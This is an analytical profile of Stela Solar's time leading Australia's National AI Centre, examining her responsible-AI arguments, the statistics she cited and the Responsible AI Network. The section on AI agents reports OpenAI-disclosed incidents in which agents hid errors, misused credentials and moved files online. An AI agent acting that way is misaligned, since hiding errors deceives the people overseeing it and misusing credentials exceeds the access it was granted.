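# Stela Solar on responsible AI adoption while leading Australia's National AI Centre

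## Stela Solar and the National AI Centre

Stela Solar is an Australian technology executive who was the first director of the National AI Centre (NAIC), from late January 2022 until 15 November 2024. Australia's government launched the centre in December 2021 to help businesses use artificial intelligence. It started inside the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), the national science agency, and moved to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources on 1 July 2024. As director, Solar urged companies to adopt AI and to do so responsibly, which means choosing and running AI systems so that they are safe, fair and reliable, and so that someone is accountable for the results.

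### From music to selling AI

At school, Solar played cello and piano and expected to become a film composer. At university, she took commerce "for my parents" and arts "for my love", she said in Macdonald's 2023 interview *Stela Solar Leads A “World First in AI”*. She studied economics and international business for commerce, and film, theatre and philosophy for arts. Her commerce degree is from the University of New South Wales, according to CSIRO's staff page *Stela Solar*, and she also holds a master's in interaction design and electronic arts from the University of Sydney.

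Solar took the first job that came along, in inside sales, selling from the office rather than on the road. She learned the technology as she went, through short courses and from customers. She spent about five years at the web security start-up M86 and then at the distributors Express Data and Ingram Micro, which supply other companies' technology to resellers. In an interview for CSIRO, she told Trend (2021) that she found early on that she liked explaining technical detail to non-technical people. She called this the basis of everything she had done since.

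Solar joined Microsoft in 2011 and worked for three years in its Sydney office and then seven in Seattle, as Sadler reported in *Govt poaches Microsoft AI head to lead new centre*. She worked in product marketing, partnerships, business development and sales strategy for the "Internet of Things" (network-connected machines and devices) before moving to AI. Her last title was Global Director, Artificial Intelligence Solution Sales and Strategy. CSIRO (2021) shortened this to "Global Director of AI Solutions" and Sadler's headline to "AI head". Both versions are misleading because they omit "sales". Solar's work was getting customers to buy and use AI, and she did not come from research or from the teams that build models. She told Macdonald that at Microsoft there was always a target to hit, and that a mission for a whole country was unlike anything she had worked towards before.

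### Why the government created the centre

Prime Minister Scott Morrison announced the centre in May 2021, the week before the federal budget, as part of an A$1.2 billion digital package that included about A$124 million for AI. The following month the government set out its reasoning, which was mostly economic, in *Australia’s AI Action Plan* (Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources, 2021). The plan cited an estimate that digital technologies, including AI, could add up to A$315 billion to the economy by 2028. It also cited a 2018 study by the data storage company Seagate, in which 80% of industry leaders expected AI to transform their business, while 63% of businesses had trouble knowing where to start.

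The centre was one response to that second figure. The government wanted it to coordinate the country's AI expertise and address the barriers that kept small and medium businesses from adopting or developing AI. It was also meant to support projects that made businesses more capable with AI, bring companies and researchers together, and attract investment. In a text archived by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Christian Porter, then industry minister, spoke of encouraging "hundreds of thousands" of smaller firms to see what AI could do for them.

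The $53.8 million over four years usually reported as the National AI Centre's initial funding also had to pay for four "AI and Digital Capability Centres". Each would specialise in one application of AI, such as robotics, and give smaller firms access to equipment, training and experts. Melissa Price, the science and technology minister, put the cost of those four at $44 million in *$44 million to build AI and digital capability centres*, with grants of up to $11 million each. That leaves about $9.8 million for the National AI Centre over the four years.

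The phrase "front door" has a similar history. InnovationAus reported in May 2021 that Morrison said the National AI Centre would be the front door for small and medium firms looking for talent, knowledge and tools. A month later, the Action Plan used the phrase for the four Capability Centres, as did Price. The distinction stopped mattering when the government ended the Capability Centres programme in the May 2023 budget and put the money to other uses, according to the official notice on the page for the *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Capability Centres Grants*. The National AI Centre, which had a much smaller share of the funding, continued.

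The Australian Information Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, welcomed the 2021 funding but said that fully funding a national AI strategy would take $250 million, about twice what the government had offered.

### What the centre was for, and what it was not

Price opened the centre on 14 December 2021. In the announcement, *Launch of National Artificial Intelligence Centre to back Australia's AI future*, she talked about Australians as both developers and early adopters of AI. The distinction between developing AI and adopting it recurs throughout Solar's later statements.

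Building AI means collecting data, training a model and turning it into a product. Adopting AI means using such a system in an organisation whose business is usually something else. Seeing Machines, a Canberra company that the department used as an example in the Action Plan, builds a computer vision system that detects when truck drivers are tired. A haulage firm that installs this system in its trucks is adopting AI. The firm needs someone to judge whether the product works on its routes and with its drivers, decide who sees the footage, and settle what happens after an alert, but it doesn't need anyone who can train a model.

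Solar told Macdonald that the centre's mission was "to accelerate positive adoption of AI across Australia". Of the many definitions of AI, she preferred the one that describes it as a technology you can train to do a specific thing, which it then does very well at scale, because businesses could work with that definition.

CSIRO placed the centre within Data61, its data and digital arm. Data61 employs AI researchers, but the centre was not a laboratory, and none of the tasks the government listed for it was research of its own. Jon Whittle, the director of Data61, described the centre's role as bringing Australia's AI expertise together and providing a coordinated approach.

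The government gave the centre no power to make rules, inspect companies or fine them, so companies could ignore its guidance without penalty. Under the Action Plan, legal change was to be handled separately, for example in a review of the Privacy Act 1988. When Macdonald asked whether the plan was to establish standards and rules, Solar answered that many organisations were already writing them. She saw the centre's role as collecting and simplifying what existed, then commissioning guidance where there were gaps.

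When Solar arrived, the closest thing Australia had to a national AI code, the government's 2019 AI Ethics Framework, was also voluntary. It set out eight principles for businesses and public bodies. Five of them say that AI should benefit people, society and the environment, respect human values, treat people fairly, keep their data private and secure, and work reliably and safely. Under the other three, people should be able to find out when AI affects them and how it works, challenge its decisions, and hold someone accountable for the results. Six companies, including Microsoft, had tested the principles in a pilot, and the government expected recipients of one grant programme to adopt them, but no general law required anyone to do so.

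Solar began with what she called a national listening tour. The centre's staff visited 135 organisations in the first year or so, and she told Macdonald that the visits shaped most of the centre's later work. That work had three parts. The centre provided basic knowledge to businesses that had not started with AI. It introduced companies to Australian researchers, because Solar found that industry was largely unaware of the country's strengths in fields such as robotics and computer vision. It also promoted better practice among organisations already using AI, and for this it launched the Responsible AI Network, a group of partner organisations offering expert guidance, in March 2023.

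### The move to the industry department

Morrison's government lost office in May 2022, and Ed Husic became minister for industry and science. The new government reviewed its predecessor's technology programmes, and InnovationAus described the roll-out of the Action Plan as slow, but the centre survived the review. In the May 2023 budget the Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced $41.2 million to extend the centre and fund a new Responsible AI Adopt Program. Through that programme, the department revived part of the old Capability Centres idea, offering grants of $3 million to $5 million for "AI Adopt Centres" that would train and advise smaller firms free of charge.

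A year later the government decided to move the centre from CSIRO to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The department's *Portfolio Budget Statements 2024–25* (2024) says the move was meant to "better connect AI advice from across Australia with government". Its summary page, *Budget 2024-25*, says the centre would be the government's flagship organisation for engaging with industry. The move put the people whose job was to encourage businesses to use AI in the department that was drafting mandatory guardrails, meaning binding duties for the use of AI in high-risk settings.

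The budget provided $39.9 million for safe and responsible AI, including $21.6 million for the "reshaped" centre and a new AI advisory body. iTnews reported in *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* that the $21.6 million covered four years, while the department's summary page lists five. Information Age reported that technology industry groups called the package "negligible" because it averaged about $8 million a year.

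Some of the money was probably not new, either. In the department's table for the measure, its own running costs rise by about $33.1 million over the five years to 2027–28, while the payments it administers for the government fall by $21.6 million, the same sum as in the headlines about the centre. This looks like a transfer from one budget line to another, though the match may be a coincidence. The department's net gain was about $11.5 million.

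The National AI Centre moved from CSIRO to the industry department on 1 July 2024, as CSIRO confirmed in *The National AI Centre has moved*. Solar is often described as director of "CSIRO's National AI Centre", which is accurate for about the first 29 months of her time there but not for the last four and a half months. Some later profiles make the opposite error and mention only the department. The dates matter most for the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, guidance published in September 2024, when Solar and her team already worked in the department.

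### Departure and succession

Solar announced her resignation on LinkedIn in November 2024 and left on the 15th. "I gave it my all and I'm proud of that", she wrote, and said the centre had reached millions of Australians and thousands of businesses. *Gig guide*, by How, attributed the figures to her and gave no breakdown. Husic credited Solar and her team with developing "Australia's first set of AI safety standards" and working with industry on responsible AI. *Gig guide* also listed AI Sprint, a three-month competition that helped start-ups get AI products ready to demonstrate.

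Less than a month after leaving, Solar joined the Australian arm of the consulting firm Accenture. How's next report on the move gave her title as managing partner for data and AI and noted that she had stepped down as co-chair of the Commonwealth Artificial Intelligence Consortium, an international body.

Her successor, Lee Hickin, also came from Microsoft. iTnews reported his 2025 appointment in *"Reshaped" National AI Centre to be run by ex-Microsoft Australia CTO*. He had spent 18 years at Microsoft in two stints, including five years as chief technology officer of Microsoft Australia, and had most recently led the company's work on AI technology and policy in Asia. His background was more technical than Solar's, but both had worked for a company that sells AI before leading a public body that promotes its use.

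Solar changed jobs again in March 2026, when Stone & Chalk named her chief executive in place of Chris Kirk, who had worked with her on AI Sprint. *Stone & Chalk appoints ex-Accenture leader Stela Solar as new CEO* (2026) reported the appointment on 27 March. Stone & Chalk gives start-ups office space, contacts and support in Sydney, Melbourne and Adelaide. It counts more than 1,500 start-ups in its network, and its partners include OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. Solar's new job is closer to building AI than her old one, since many of the companies she now supports make technology for others to adopt.

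## Solar's case for responsible AI in business

Solar (2024) made the case most fully in *Doing AI well*, a short talk that the Royal Society of New South Wales printed in its journal. According to an editor's footnote, ChatGPT 3.5 edited the transcript, with instructions to cut "uh" and "um", use British spelling and tidy the full stops. Those edits shouldn't have changed any numbers, but most of the talk's main statistics differ somewhat from their likely sources. A reader can't tell whether Solar, the transcriber or ChatGPT introduced a given error.

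In outline, Solar argues that employees already use AI, often without telling anyone. The risk depends on the use, and many uses carry little risk. AI can make scarce expertise go further. It can also repeat the biases in its data. People can find and reduce those biases, but most organisations don't check for them. She concludes that leaders should adopt AI and get better at using it, beginning with a policy on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or designs.

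### What "doing AI well" leaves out

Solar defined AI for Macdonald as a technology you train to do a specific thing at scale. This definition suits a system that reads mammograms or scores loan applications, where a business can identify the intended task and test whether the system does it. It fits a general chatbot less well, because there is no single task to test.

She defined responsible AI more loosely. She told the audience not to "get too connected" to the word "responsibly", since some people call the same thing ethics, others trustworthiness, and others "safety, diversity, inclusion". She said industry wants to do AI well but struggles to work out how.

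This is a sensible way to talk to a business owner who has no time for terminology, but the words stand for different questions. Safety is about whether a system could hurt someone, while ethics includes whether an organisation should use it at all. Suppose a company scores its employees' moods from their private messages. The system could be accurate, secure and equally reliable for men and women, and many people would still say that no employer should run it. The phrase "doing AI well" doesn't obviously allow for that answer, because it presupposes that the company will go ahead. It also makes it easy to count commercial success as responsibility.

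### Hidden use and the policy that should come first

Solar said that 30 to 40% of employees were using generative AI at work and that 68% "are not telling anyone about it". The second figure probably comes from a survey by Fishbowl, a messaging app for professionals. According to Tech.co's *68% of ChatGPT Users Admit Hiding It From Their Boss*, 5,067 of the 11,793 respondents (43%) used AI tools for work, and 68% of those users had not told their boss. *Employees Tap ChatGPT, but Keep It Quiet* (Eddy, 2023), published in February, listed Amazon, Google, IBM and Twitter among the respondents' employers.

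The origin of "30 to 40%" is less clear. Tech.co described the 43% as up almost 50% since early January, which would put the January figure at about 29%. Solar may have been giving a range between the two polls. The respondents were users of one app who chose to answer, so they are a poor sample of employees in general. The question was also about telling the boss, and someone who hides AI use from a manager may discuss it freely with coworkers.

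The 68% is a share of employees who use AI, not of all staff. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 employees, of whom 350 use AI, 238 people would be hiding their use if 68% of users kept quiet.

In a 2024 interview, UNSW BusinessThink's *Resilience in AI leadership*, Solar again said that 68% of AI users kept quiet about it, but she gave a much higher rate of use, 85% of Australian knowledge workers. At those rates, a company of 1,000 such workers would have 578 hidden users. It would be a coincidence if the share who kept quiet had stayed at exactly 68% while use roughly doubled. If the Fishbowl survey is the source of the 68%, the figure dates from a few months after ChatGPT's release and is of little use to an employer in late 2026.

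Solar argued that leaders who don't know their staff are using generative AI also don't know what staff are sharing or with which services, and miss a sign that people have found better ways to work. She therefore said that organisations must have a generative AI policy, whatever they think of the technology. Her advice doesn't depend on the exact number of employees involved, since a handful pasting customer records into an unapproved service is enough to cause trouble.

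A policy may not bring hidden AI use into the open. Fortune (2023) reported that Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, had met many people who used AI on their own phones at companies that banned it. Others feared that managers would think less of work they knew AI had produced. Some feared losing their jobs, which gives a person who has automated 90% of a role good reason not to mention it. A policy that permits some tools addresses the use of personal phones but does much less about the fear of redundancy.

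In the UNSW BusinessThink interview, Solar said that generative AI had reversed the usual order, in which leaders choose a technology and pass it down. She advised organisations to make staff feel safe enough to say what was and wasn't working, and to design AI systems with the people who know the customers and the process. This would do more than a written policy, although it would also require more from employers.

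### Low-risk uses and scarce experts

Solar complained that public discussion treated AI either as a grave danger or as the answer to everything. Businesses had told the centre that people now saw even basic prediction and pattern-finding as high-risk. She countered that some transport and infrastructure systems in Sydney had used machine learning and data science for 40 years.

Solar was right that risk depends on the use, but simple techniques aren't always low-risk. Predicting whether a customer will repay a loan takes only basic statistics, yet it can determine who gets to buy a house. An employee can also use the same chatbot to tidy up meeting notes one day and rank job applicants the next, so an organisation has to assess each use, not just approve the product once.

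Solar's best examples of benefit came from health care, which has too few professionals. At Royal Perth Hospital, she said, a team of four monitors 200 patients remotely. The system gathers vital signs and other health data so that doctors can go to the patients who need them rather than check beds one by one. She also cited Dr Helen Fraser (the transcript's spelling), who built models to read mammograms. The models handle the simplest scans, either ruling out an anomaly or detecting an obvious one, and leave doctors more time for difficult scans.

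Solar gave no results for either the hospital or the mammogram example. Judging the hospital system would require knowing how many deteriorating patients it missed and how often it raised a false alarm. Such figures matter even more for mammograms, because if the model wrongly clears a scan as "simple" and no doctor looks at it again, nobody will catch the missed cancer. How much expertise AI saves depends partly on how much checking it still needs.

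Her generative AI examples were lower-stakes and more unusual. Researchers at Data61 built a tool that creates "honeypots", fake files that look valuable and draw attackers away from the real ones. NASA engineers specify a part's dimensions, material and the spaces it must leave clear, and the software designs a strong, light structure within those limits. Shell uses a similar approach to lay out wind farms. In each case someone defines the problem tightly beforehand, and in the last two an engineer can test the result before building anything, while an employee asking a chatbot for advice has neither safeguard. Solar recognised part of this difference when she saw more promise in generative AI that works on an organisation's own controlled data than in consumer products trained on "very broad, uncontrolled data sets".

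### Finding bias in a loan model

"AI hasn't brought new bias to us", Solar said. She had explained to Macdonald that all data comes from the past, the past was unequal, and a model built on that data can repeat inequalities nobody has noticed. In *More About The Bias Within AI From Stela Solar* (Foyster, 2023), the remedies she listed were preparing the data, intercepting the system's decisions and having diverse teams build the system. She also thought AI could expose existing bias, and the talk included two examples.

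One was EY, the accounting and consulting firm, which provides banks with a system for approving loans. Solar said that EY used "an AI model called FAIR-learn", found that women had a 7% disadvantage, and used the same toolkit to cut it to 0.3%. Two published accounts of EY's work with Fairlearn give different numbers. In the earlier one, Microsoft described a model that EY had trained on banks' mortgage decisions. The model approved men more often than women by 15.3 percentage points, and EY reduced the gap to 0.43 points. The later one, *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit* (Dudík, Chen and colleagues, 2020), reports a reduction from 8 points to 1. Solar was working at Microsoft, which started Fairlearn, when both appeared.

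Fairlearn is free software, not an AI model. It compares a model's results across groups of people, and an analyst has to choose the groups and decide what counts as unfair. Solar said that the loan system had run for a long time without AI and that AI then revealed its bias, but in both published accounts the biased system was a machine learning model.

Dudík and colleagues also found something that doesn't fit the story of women losing out. They had more than 300,000 loan applications and trained a model on 70% of them to predict who would fall more than 90 days behind on payments within a year. The model never received the applicant's sex as an input. On the remaining 30% it made these errors, before and after the team retrained it:

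| Error | Women, before | Men, before | Women, after | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected people who would have repaid | 27% | 35% | 32% | 33% |
| Approved people who then defaulted | 37% | 31% | 32% | 33% |

The original model rejected creditworthy men more often than creditworthy women. To even out the errors, the team repeatedly gave some past applications more weight and retrained the model. The lender's estimated costs hardly changed, but the new model rejected 320 of every 1,000 women who would have repaid, up from 270. It also approved fewer women who went on to default, sparing more of them debts they couldn't repay. Whether this is an improvement depends on which error one thinks does more harm.

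The team also tried setting a different cut-off score for each sex, which worked about as well. Lenders can't use this method in the United States because it requires knowing the applicant's sex at the time of the decision, which equal credit law forbids. The method is fairer by one common measure but illegal, and a single label for ethics, fairness and compliance would hide that conflict. Dudík and colleagues themselves warned that no software would "solve" fairness.

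There is better evidence for Solar's general point about women and credit. Liu and Liang found that women generally defaulted no more often than men with the same credit score, and sometimes less often (Gies College of Business, 2025). A lender that relies on the score alone will therefore underestimate some women's creditworthiness.

### Women applying when an AI will assess them

Solar's other example was Sapia.ai, an Australian company whose chatbot conducts early job interviews. She said a study with a UK university found that 37% more women applied when they knew an AI would assess them. In October 2023 Foyster quoted her as saying 30%.

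The study is *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2024), by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci of Monash University in Australia and the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. They advertised a real web developer job in the United States, and 726 people expressed interest, about a quarter of them women. The researchers invited everyone to answer the same five interview questions. They told some applicants, chosen at random, that AI would evaluate the answers, and told the rest that a hiring team would.

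Of the women who expected a human team, 51.6% finished the application. The rate was about 18 percentage points higher among women who expected AI, a relative increase of 35%. This is close to Solar's 37%, but it comes from roughly 170 women who had already shown interest in one job. She also left out the men, whose completion rate was 60.4% in the human group and 13 points lower in the AI group. Women made up 22% of the completed applications in the human group and 29% in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

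Sapia.ai was also imprecise about the result. In its press release, *Sapia.ai Announces Independent Research Findings*, it claimed a "36% increase" in women applying, but the 36% in the paper is the reduction in the gap between men's and women's completion rates.

This experiment measured what applicants expected from AI, so a biased tool could attract just as many women if they believed it was fair. Solar allowed for this when she said that some people might feel more fairly treated by AI systems "if those systems are designed responsibly and fairly".

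A second experiment in the same paper supports her better, though she didn't mention it. Recruiters scored women lower than men when they could see the applicants' names, and the gap disappeared when they could also see the AI's scores. It also disappeared when the researchers hid the names, as Monash University's *How artificial intelligence is unmasking bias throughout the recruitment process* noted, and an employer can hide names without buying any AI.

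### How many organisations check

Solar ended by saying that more than 74% of organisations worldwide weren't checking their data for quality or bias, and more than 65% weren't checking for drift. Drift happens when conditions change after a model is trained. For example, if a bank trains a loan model while interest rates are low, the model's predictions may get worse when rates rise, and the bank won't notice unless it compares them with what borrowers do.

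Solar didn't name her source, but it was probably a survey of 7,502 businesses by IBM (2022), which found that 74% were "not reducing unintended bias" and 68% were "not tracking performance variations and model drift". The second figure is consistent with Solar's "more than 65%". The first is about a different activity, since a company can check its data carefully without reducing any bias it finds.

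The survey probably overstates the neglect of safeguards among companies with AI in operation, though by how much is unclear. Only 35% of the businesses surveyed were using AI, while another 42% were exploring it, and IBM's commentary on the missing safeguards covers companies that were using AI or planning to. A company that is still planning has no model to track for drift. The survey does support Solar's explanation for the neglect: 63% of companies said they lacked the skills and training to manage trustworthy AI, and 57% lacked company guidelines.

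### From managing AI to adopting more of it

Solar had argued for more adoption since her first months in the job. According to Data Futurology, she said on a 2022 podcast that Australia was running a little behind on AI. The podcast's summary put the share of Australian businesses using AI at 2%, while IBM put it at 24% for the same year. IBM left out sole traders and surveyed people with influence over their company's technology decisions, which may explain much of the difference.

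By 2024 she was saying that businesses that applied AI saw better decisions, lower costs and new revenue. She made the case more urgent in the UNSW BusinessThink interview by citing a consultancy's finding that about 40% of chief executives didn't expect their business to be viable in ten years, which she attributed to disruption from AI. The finding is evidence that executives were worried, but not of whether a particular AI system would help them.

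This is the weakest step in her argument. If staff are already using AI in secret, their employer should find out and set some rules, but it doesn't follow that the employer should use more AI. A small accounting firm could write a careful policy, approve one tool for drafting emails and reasonably stop there. To persuade it to go further, Solar would need evidence of AI's benefits and costs for similar firms, including those whose projects failed. In her talk, she described only successes, most of them from large organisations.

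### Whether leadership is enough when AI acts on its own

Solar told Macdonald in 2023 that "AI is only as good as we lead it", because it is a tool for getting the outcomes people want. This principle is harder to apply to AI agents than to the systems she had in mind, because an agent carries out tasks with many steps and chooses most of the steps itself, often with access to files, accounts and the internet.

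OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published cases in which its agents did things nobody had asked for. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported the first batch under a new disclosure framework in September. The behaviour included hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online, according to *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala). *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported another four in October, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

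These cases count against Solar's premise. OpenAI knows its models far better than any customer does, and it still didn't get the behaviour it wanted. A business that buys an agent can have good leaders and a good policy and still get a bad result because of how the developer trained the model.

Solar could fairly reply that the premise is about responsibility. Companies answer for employees who act on their own initiative, and managing those employees is still worthwhile. Likewise, an organisation decides which accounts an AI agent can open, which actions need a person's approval and who reads the logs. The September cases also came from training and evaluation, and involved models that OpenAI had not released. Finding problems at that stage is part of what she meant by doing AI well. In the 2024 UNSW BusinessThink interview, she also said she expected agents to be the next wave, and warned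 that people tend to give AI "a lot of trust and authority".

The reply works for the choices a business controls, but less well for the two critical cases, because nobody can manage behaviour they don't know about. Solar had made the same point about employees when she called "hidden dynamics and hidden use" one of the highest risks for any organisation. With agents, an employer can reduce that risk by limiting access and keeping its own records, but it also needs the developer to find and report problems quickly, which no workplace policy can ensure.

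## How the Responsible AI Network worked

Solar told the Royal Society of New South Wales that the centre built the Responsible AI Network to spread good practice among organisations that weren't checking their data or their models. The idea grew out of the listening tour, which ran from June to October 2022.

### What the listening tour found

Solar said the centre visited 135 organisations, but most of them probably came to a meeting instead. The National AI Centre's *Listening tour* (2024) describes round-table discussions at a handful of hosts, including universities, AI hubs and Data61. Most of the hosts already had programmes or researchers in responsible AI. The participants were therefore well placed to identify gaps in AI guidance, but they were not representative of Australian businesses.

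Participants said there was plenty of discussion of principles and ethics but too few concrete tools. They were unsure which laws applied to uses such as facial recognition, and who inside an organisation should govern AI. Some had sound practices of their own but couldn't see what their suppliers did. Small firms tended to "go to who they know", so one that knew a technology vendor took a different approach from one that knew a university.

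Solar told Macdonald that larger businesses were twice as likely to be benefiting from AI as smaller ones, and that 60 to 65% of small and medium businesses were asking how to get started. She didn't give a source for either figure. The second is close to the 63% in the Seagate study that the government had cited in 2021, but that figure covered businesses in general. *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) found that 44% of small and medium enterprises were using AI by February 2026, and that confidence, clarity and trust still lagged.

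### Pillars, partners and think tanks

Ed Husic and the centre launched the network in Sydney on 16 March 2023. CSIRO (2023) named nine "Knowledge Partners" that would supply the expertise:

- three industry associations: the Australian Industry Group, the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA) and the Tech Council of Australia
- three research groups: Data61, the Gradient Institute and the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney
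- Standards Australia, the Ethics Centre and the Committee for Economic Development of Australia.

Two of the three industry associations represent technology companies, and the nine included no union or consumer group.

The centre was to collect and simplify the guidance because, Solar said, no business would go "hunting around" for all the frameworks and work out how they fitted together. Standards alone included 17 published documents on AI, with 26 more on the way, according to Standards Australia's *New network to boost responsible AI use by Australian industry*.

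The centre sorted the guidance under six pillars. These are examples from CSIRO's *Responsible AI Network resources archive*, a list that dates from after late 2023:

| Pillar | What a firm could use it for | Examples on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Finding out which rules apply or may be coming | A report on AI regulation by the AIIA and KPMG; a summary of the EU's AI Act |
| Standards | Setting up a repeatable way to manage AI | ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems |
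| Principles | Turning Australia's eight AI ethics principles into tasks | A practice guide by the Gradient Institute |
| Governance | Deciding who oversees AI and how | A statement on generative AI by the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator; an overview of foreign AI rules |
| Leadership | Deciding what AI is for and how to judge it | A report on measures of success by IEEE, an engineering body; a report on generative AI's economic value by Microsoft and the Tech Council |
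| Technology | Choosing and checking systems | A review template by the software company Atlassian; an OECD framework for comparing tools |

The list has 18 items, including five under "design", a pillar the centre added later. The centre commissioned or helped to make three of them. It had collected guidance more than it had simplified it, and a business owner still had to work out which documents mattered. Microsoft and Google, which both sell AI, each supplied a design toolkit, and Google was also a "Foundation Partner" of the centre.

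Three think tanks advised the centre on responsible AI, diversity and inclusion, and "AI at scale", which meant moving from pilot projects to full use. Solar said they had 57 members and met every month to find gaps and plan the centre's next projects. They drew on a wider range of people than the partners did, including First Nations Australians and workers' rights organisations, according to *Leaders appointed for National AI Centre Think Tanks*, from CSIRO's Data61. Their first meeting was due in August 2022. By September 2023 the centre was replacing them with a single group, which CSIRO's *NAIC Think Tanks* calls the Responsible AI at Scale Think Tank.

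Joining the network was easy. The centre's sign-up form, copied in the mailing-list post *National Artificial Intelligence Centre*, had fields for a name, an employer and some details about the employer's use of AI, and a yes/no box for interest in joining. It required no commitment. That suits a programme trying to reach busy small firms, but it also makes membership alone weak evidence of how a company uses AI.

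### An illustration: a small firm screening job applicants

Suppose a cleaning company in Brisbane has 40 staff and gets more job applications than its owner can read. The owner is considering buying software that ranks applicants. The resources in this hypothetical example come from the network's list.

The owner would start with *leadership* by deciding whether the software may reject people or only sort applications. The IEEE report could prompt the owner to measure something besides hours saved, such as whether the people hired do well and stay.

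Under *law*, the owner needs to know how discrimination law applies when software rejects an applicant, and whether privacy law covers applicants' data. The AIIA and KPMG report surveys AI regulation for people who write policies. It would give the owner some background but probably wouldn't answer these questions, so the owner would still need to call a lawyer or an employers' association.

For *principles*, the Gradient Institute's guide suggests steps such as impact assessments, fairness measures and pilots. The owner could try the software on 60 past applicants, half of them women. It might shortlist 12 men and 8 women, or 40% of the men and 27% of the women. Chance alone would often produce a gap that large, and a company this size may never have enough applicants to tell whether the software is biased, though the vendor might, because it has many customers.

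Under *technology*, Atlassian's template is probably the most useful item on the list, because it guides an organisation through a review for unintended bias and harm. Under *standards*, ISO/IEC 42001 requires more than a 40-person company is likely to need, though the owner could ask whether the vendor follows it. *Governance* means naming someone to check the rejections, keep records and answer complaints. The main governance items on the list cover online safety and foreign regulation, so they wouldn't help much.

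The pillars would lead this owner to ask sensible questions, but the vendor has the most important evidence, and few organisations ask for it. The *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), a survey of 418 organisations by the market research firm Fifth Quadrant, found that 67% used AI systems from outside vendors. Only 21% had assessed a vendor's claims about performance, the lowest figure for any practice in the survey.

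### Was it a world first?

CSIRO called the network "world-first" at its launch. Solar told Macdonald that other countries had formed partnerships on responsible AI, but that Australia's took an "all of ecosystem approach" by combining experts from many fields. She didn't name those partnerships.

The OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* describes similar bodies in Canada, France and Japan, which bring together AI experts, policymakers, industry, scientists and civil society to support responsible adoption. The Canadian and French centres opened in 2020. They run applied projects across borders, whereas the network offered guidance to one country's businesses. Australia may well have been the first to do exactly that, but the claim means little when the description is so narrow.

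### The "sliding doors moment"

At the launch, Solar argued that Australia had "a sliding doors moment", a turning point that could go either way, to build a competitive advantage in responsible AI and "take it to the world". She reasoned that Australia had moved early on AI ethics principles and had world-leading researchers in the field.

The idea is plausible for a single company. Organisations on the listening tour linked winning the trust of customers and communities to their ability to innovate with AI. Some successful ones said that designing systems with customers had helped.

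The survey evidence is weaker than it looks. In 2025, 31% of Fifth Quadrant's respondents said that a responsible approach gave them a significant advantage over competitors, and another 52% claimed a slight advantage. The 31% was up from 27% a year earlier, a rise that could be due to chance. To the extent that these organisations compete with one another, they can't all be ahead. Among organisations with the fewest responsible AI practices, 16% reported a significant advantage, compared with 56% of those with the most. But the organisations with the most practices were also larger and had used AI for longer, so their success may have paid for the practices.

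None of this tests Solar's claim about the country. Testing it would take evidence such as contracts won abroad because buyers trusted Australian AI more. An early start on ethics principles is a doubtful basis for the claim, since the centre found on its tour that the principles weren't widely known among participants. Other countries can also easily copy principles and free guidance. The government still made the argument in 2025, when its page for small businesses, *Discover your responsible AI maturity*, called responsible AI "a strategic advantage".

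### What came out of it

The clearest product, and the one with the most traceable effect, was the Gradient Institute's guide to putting the ethics principles into practice, which the centre commissioned and released in June 2023. A year later, Australia's federal, state and territory governments drew on it for their joint framework for checking their own AI systems, according to Gradient Institute's *National framework for the assurance of AI in government* (2024). That is a real result for a small programme, although the network was for businesses rather than governments.

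The centre and its partners also ran webinars and workshops. No count of the network's members has been found, nor has any public evaluation of it, though one may exist.

The day after the network's launch, officials told Husic that the Responsible AI Index was a chance to "benchmark the success" of initiatives such as the network. Their brief, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Launch of the Responsible AI Index Report by the Gradient Institute* (2023), came with the results of the 2022 survey. Those results would have made a good baseline because the fieldwork ended four months before the launch.

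### What the Responsible AI Index can show

The index is an online survey of people who make decisions about AI in organisations with at least 20 employees. The centre sponsored the 2024 and 2025 editions.

| Edition | Fieldwork | Respondents | Mean score out of 100 | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October–November 2022 | 439 | 62 | Three-quarters self-rating, one-quarter actions taken |
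| 2024 | March–April 2024 | 413 | 44 | 38 practices in place or planned |
| 2025 | April–May 2025 | 418 | 43 | 45 practices in place or planned |

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) changed the method and warned that most of the data couldn't be compared with earlier years, so the fall in the overall score from 62 to 44 doesn't mean that businesses got worse. These were the first results from after the launch, and the earlier overall score can't serve as a baseline for them.

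The new score also gives generous credit for plans. An organisation gets two points for each practice it has in place and one for each it plans to adopt, so a company that planned to adopt every practice but had not yet adopted any would score 50, which is above average.

A few figures are available from both before and after the change. The share of organisations with material explaining their AI's inputs and decisions rose from 26% in 2022 to 39% in 2024. But the 2022 survey included organisations that only intended to start using AI within a year, and the 2024 survey left them out, which alone would raise the figure. Awareness of the ethics principles, which the network was supposed to promote, fell from 70% to 67%. Fifth Quadrant nevertheless described the 67% as a sign that the department's efforts were "having a significant impact".

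The survey's best-known finding is the gap between what organisations say and what they do. It measured average agreement with eight statements (78%) and average take-up of eight practices chosen as examples (29%), and nobody inspected the businesses. It therefore can't support Husic's claim, in *Aussie businesses need more guidance on safe AI adoption*, that 78% of businesses thought their use of AI was safe and responsible and that they were right only 29% of the time. For privacy and security, the statement was that the organisation's AI complied with the relevant regulations. The matching practice was having reported security vulnerabilities in AI systems, which a company that had found none could not have done.

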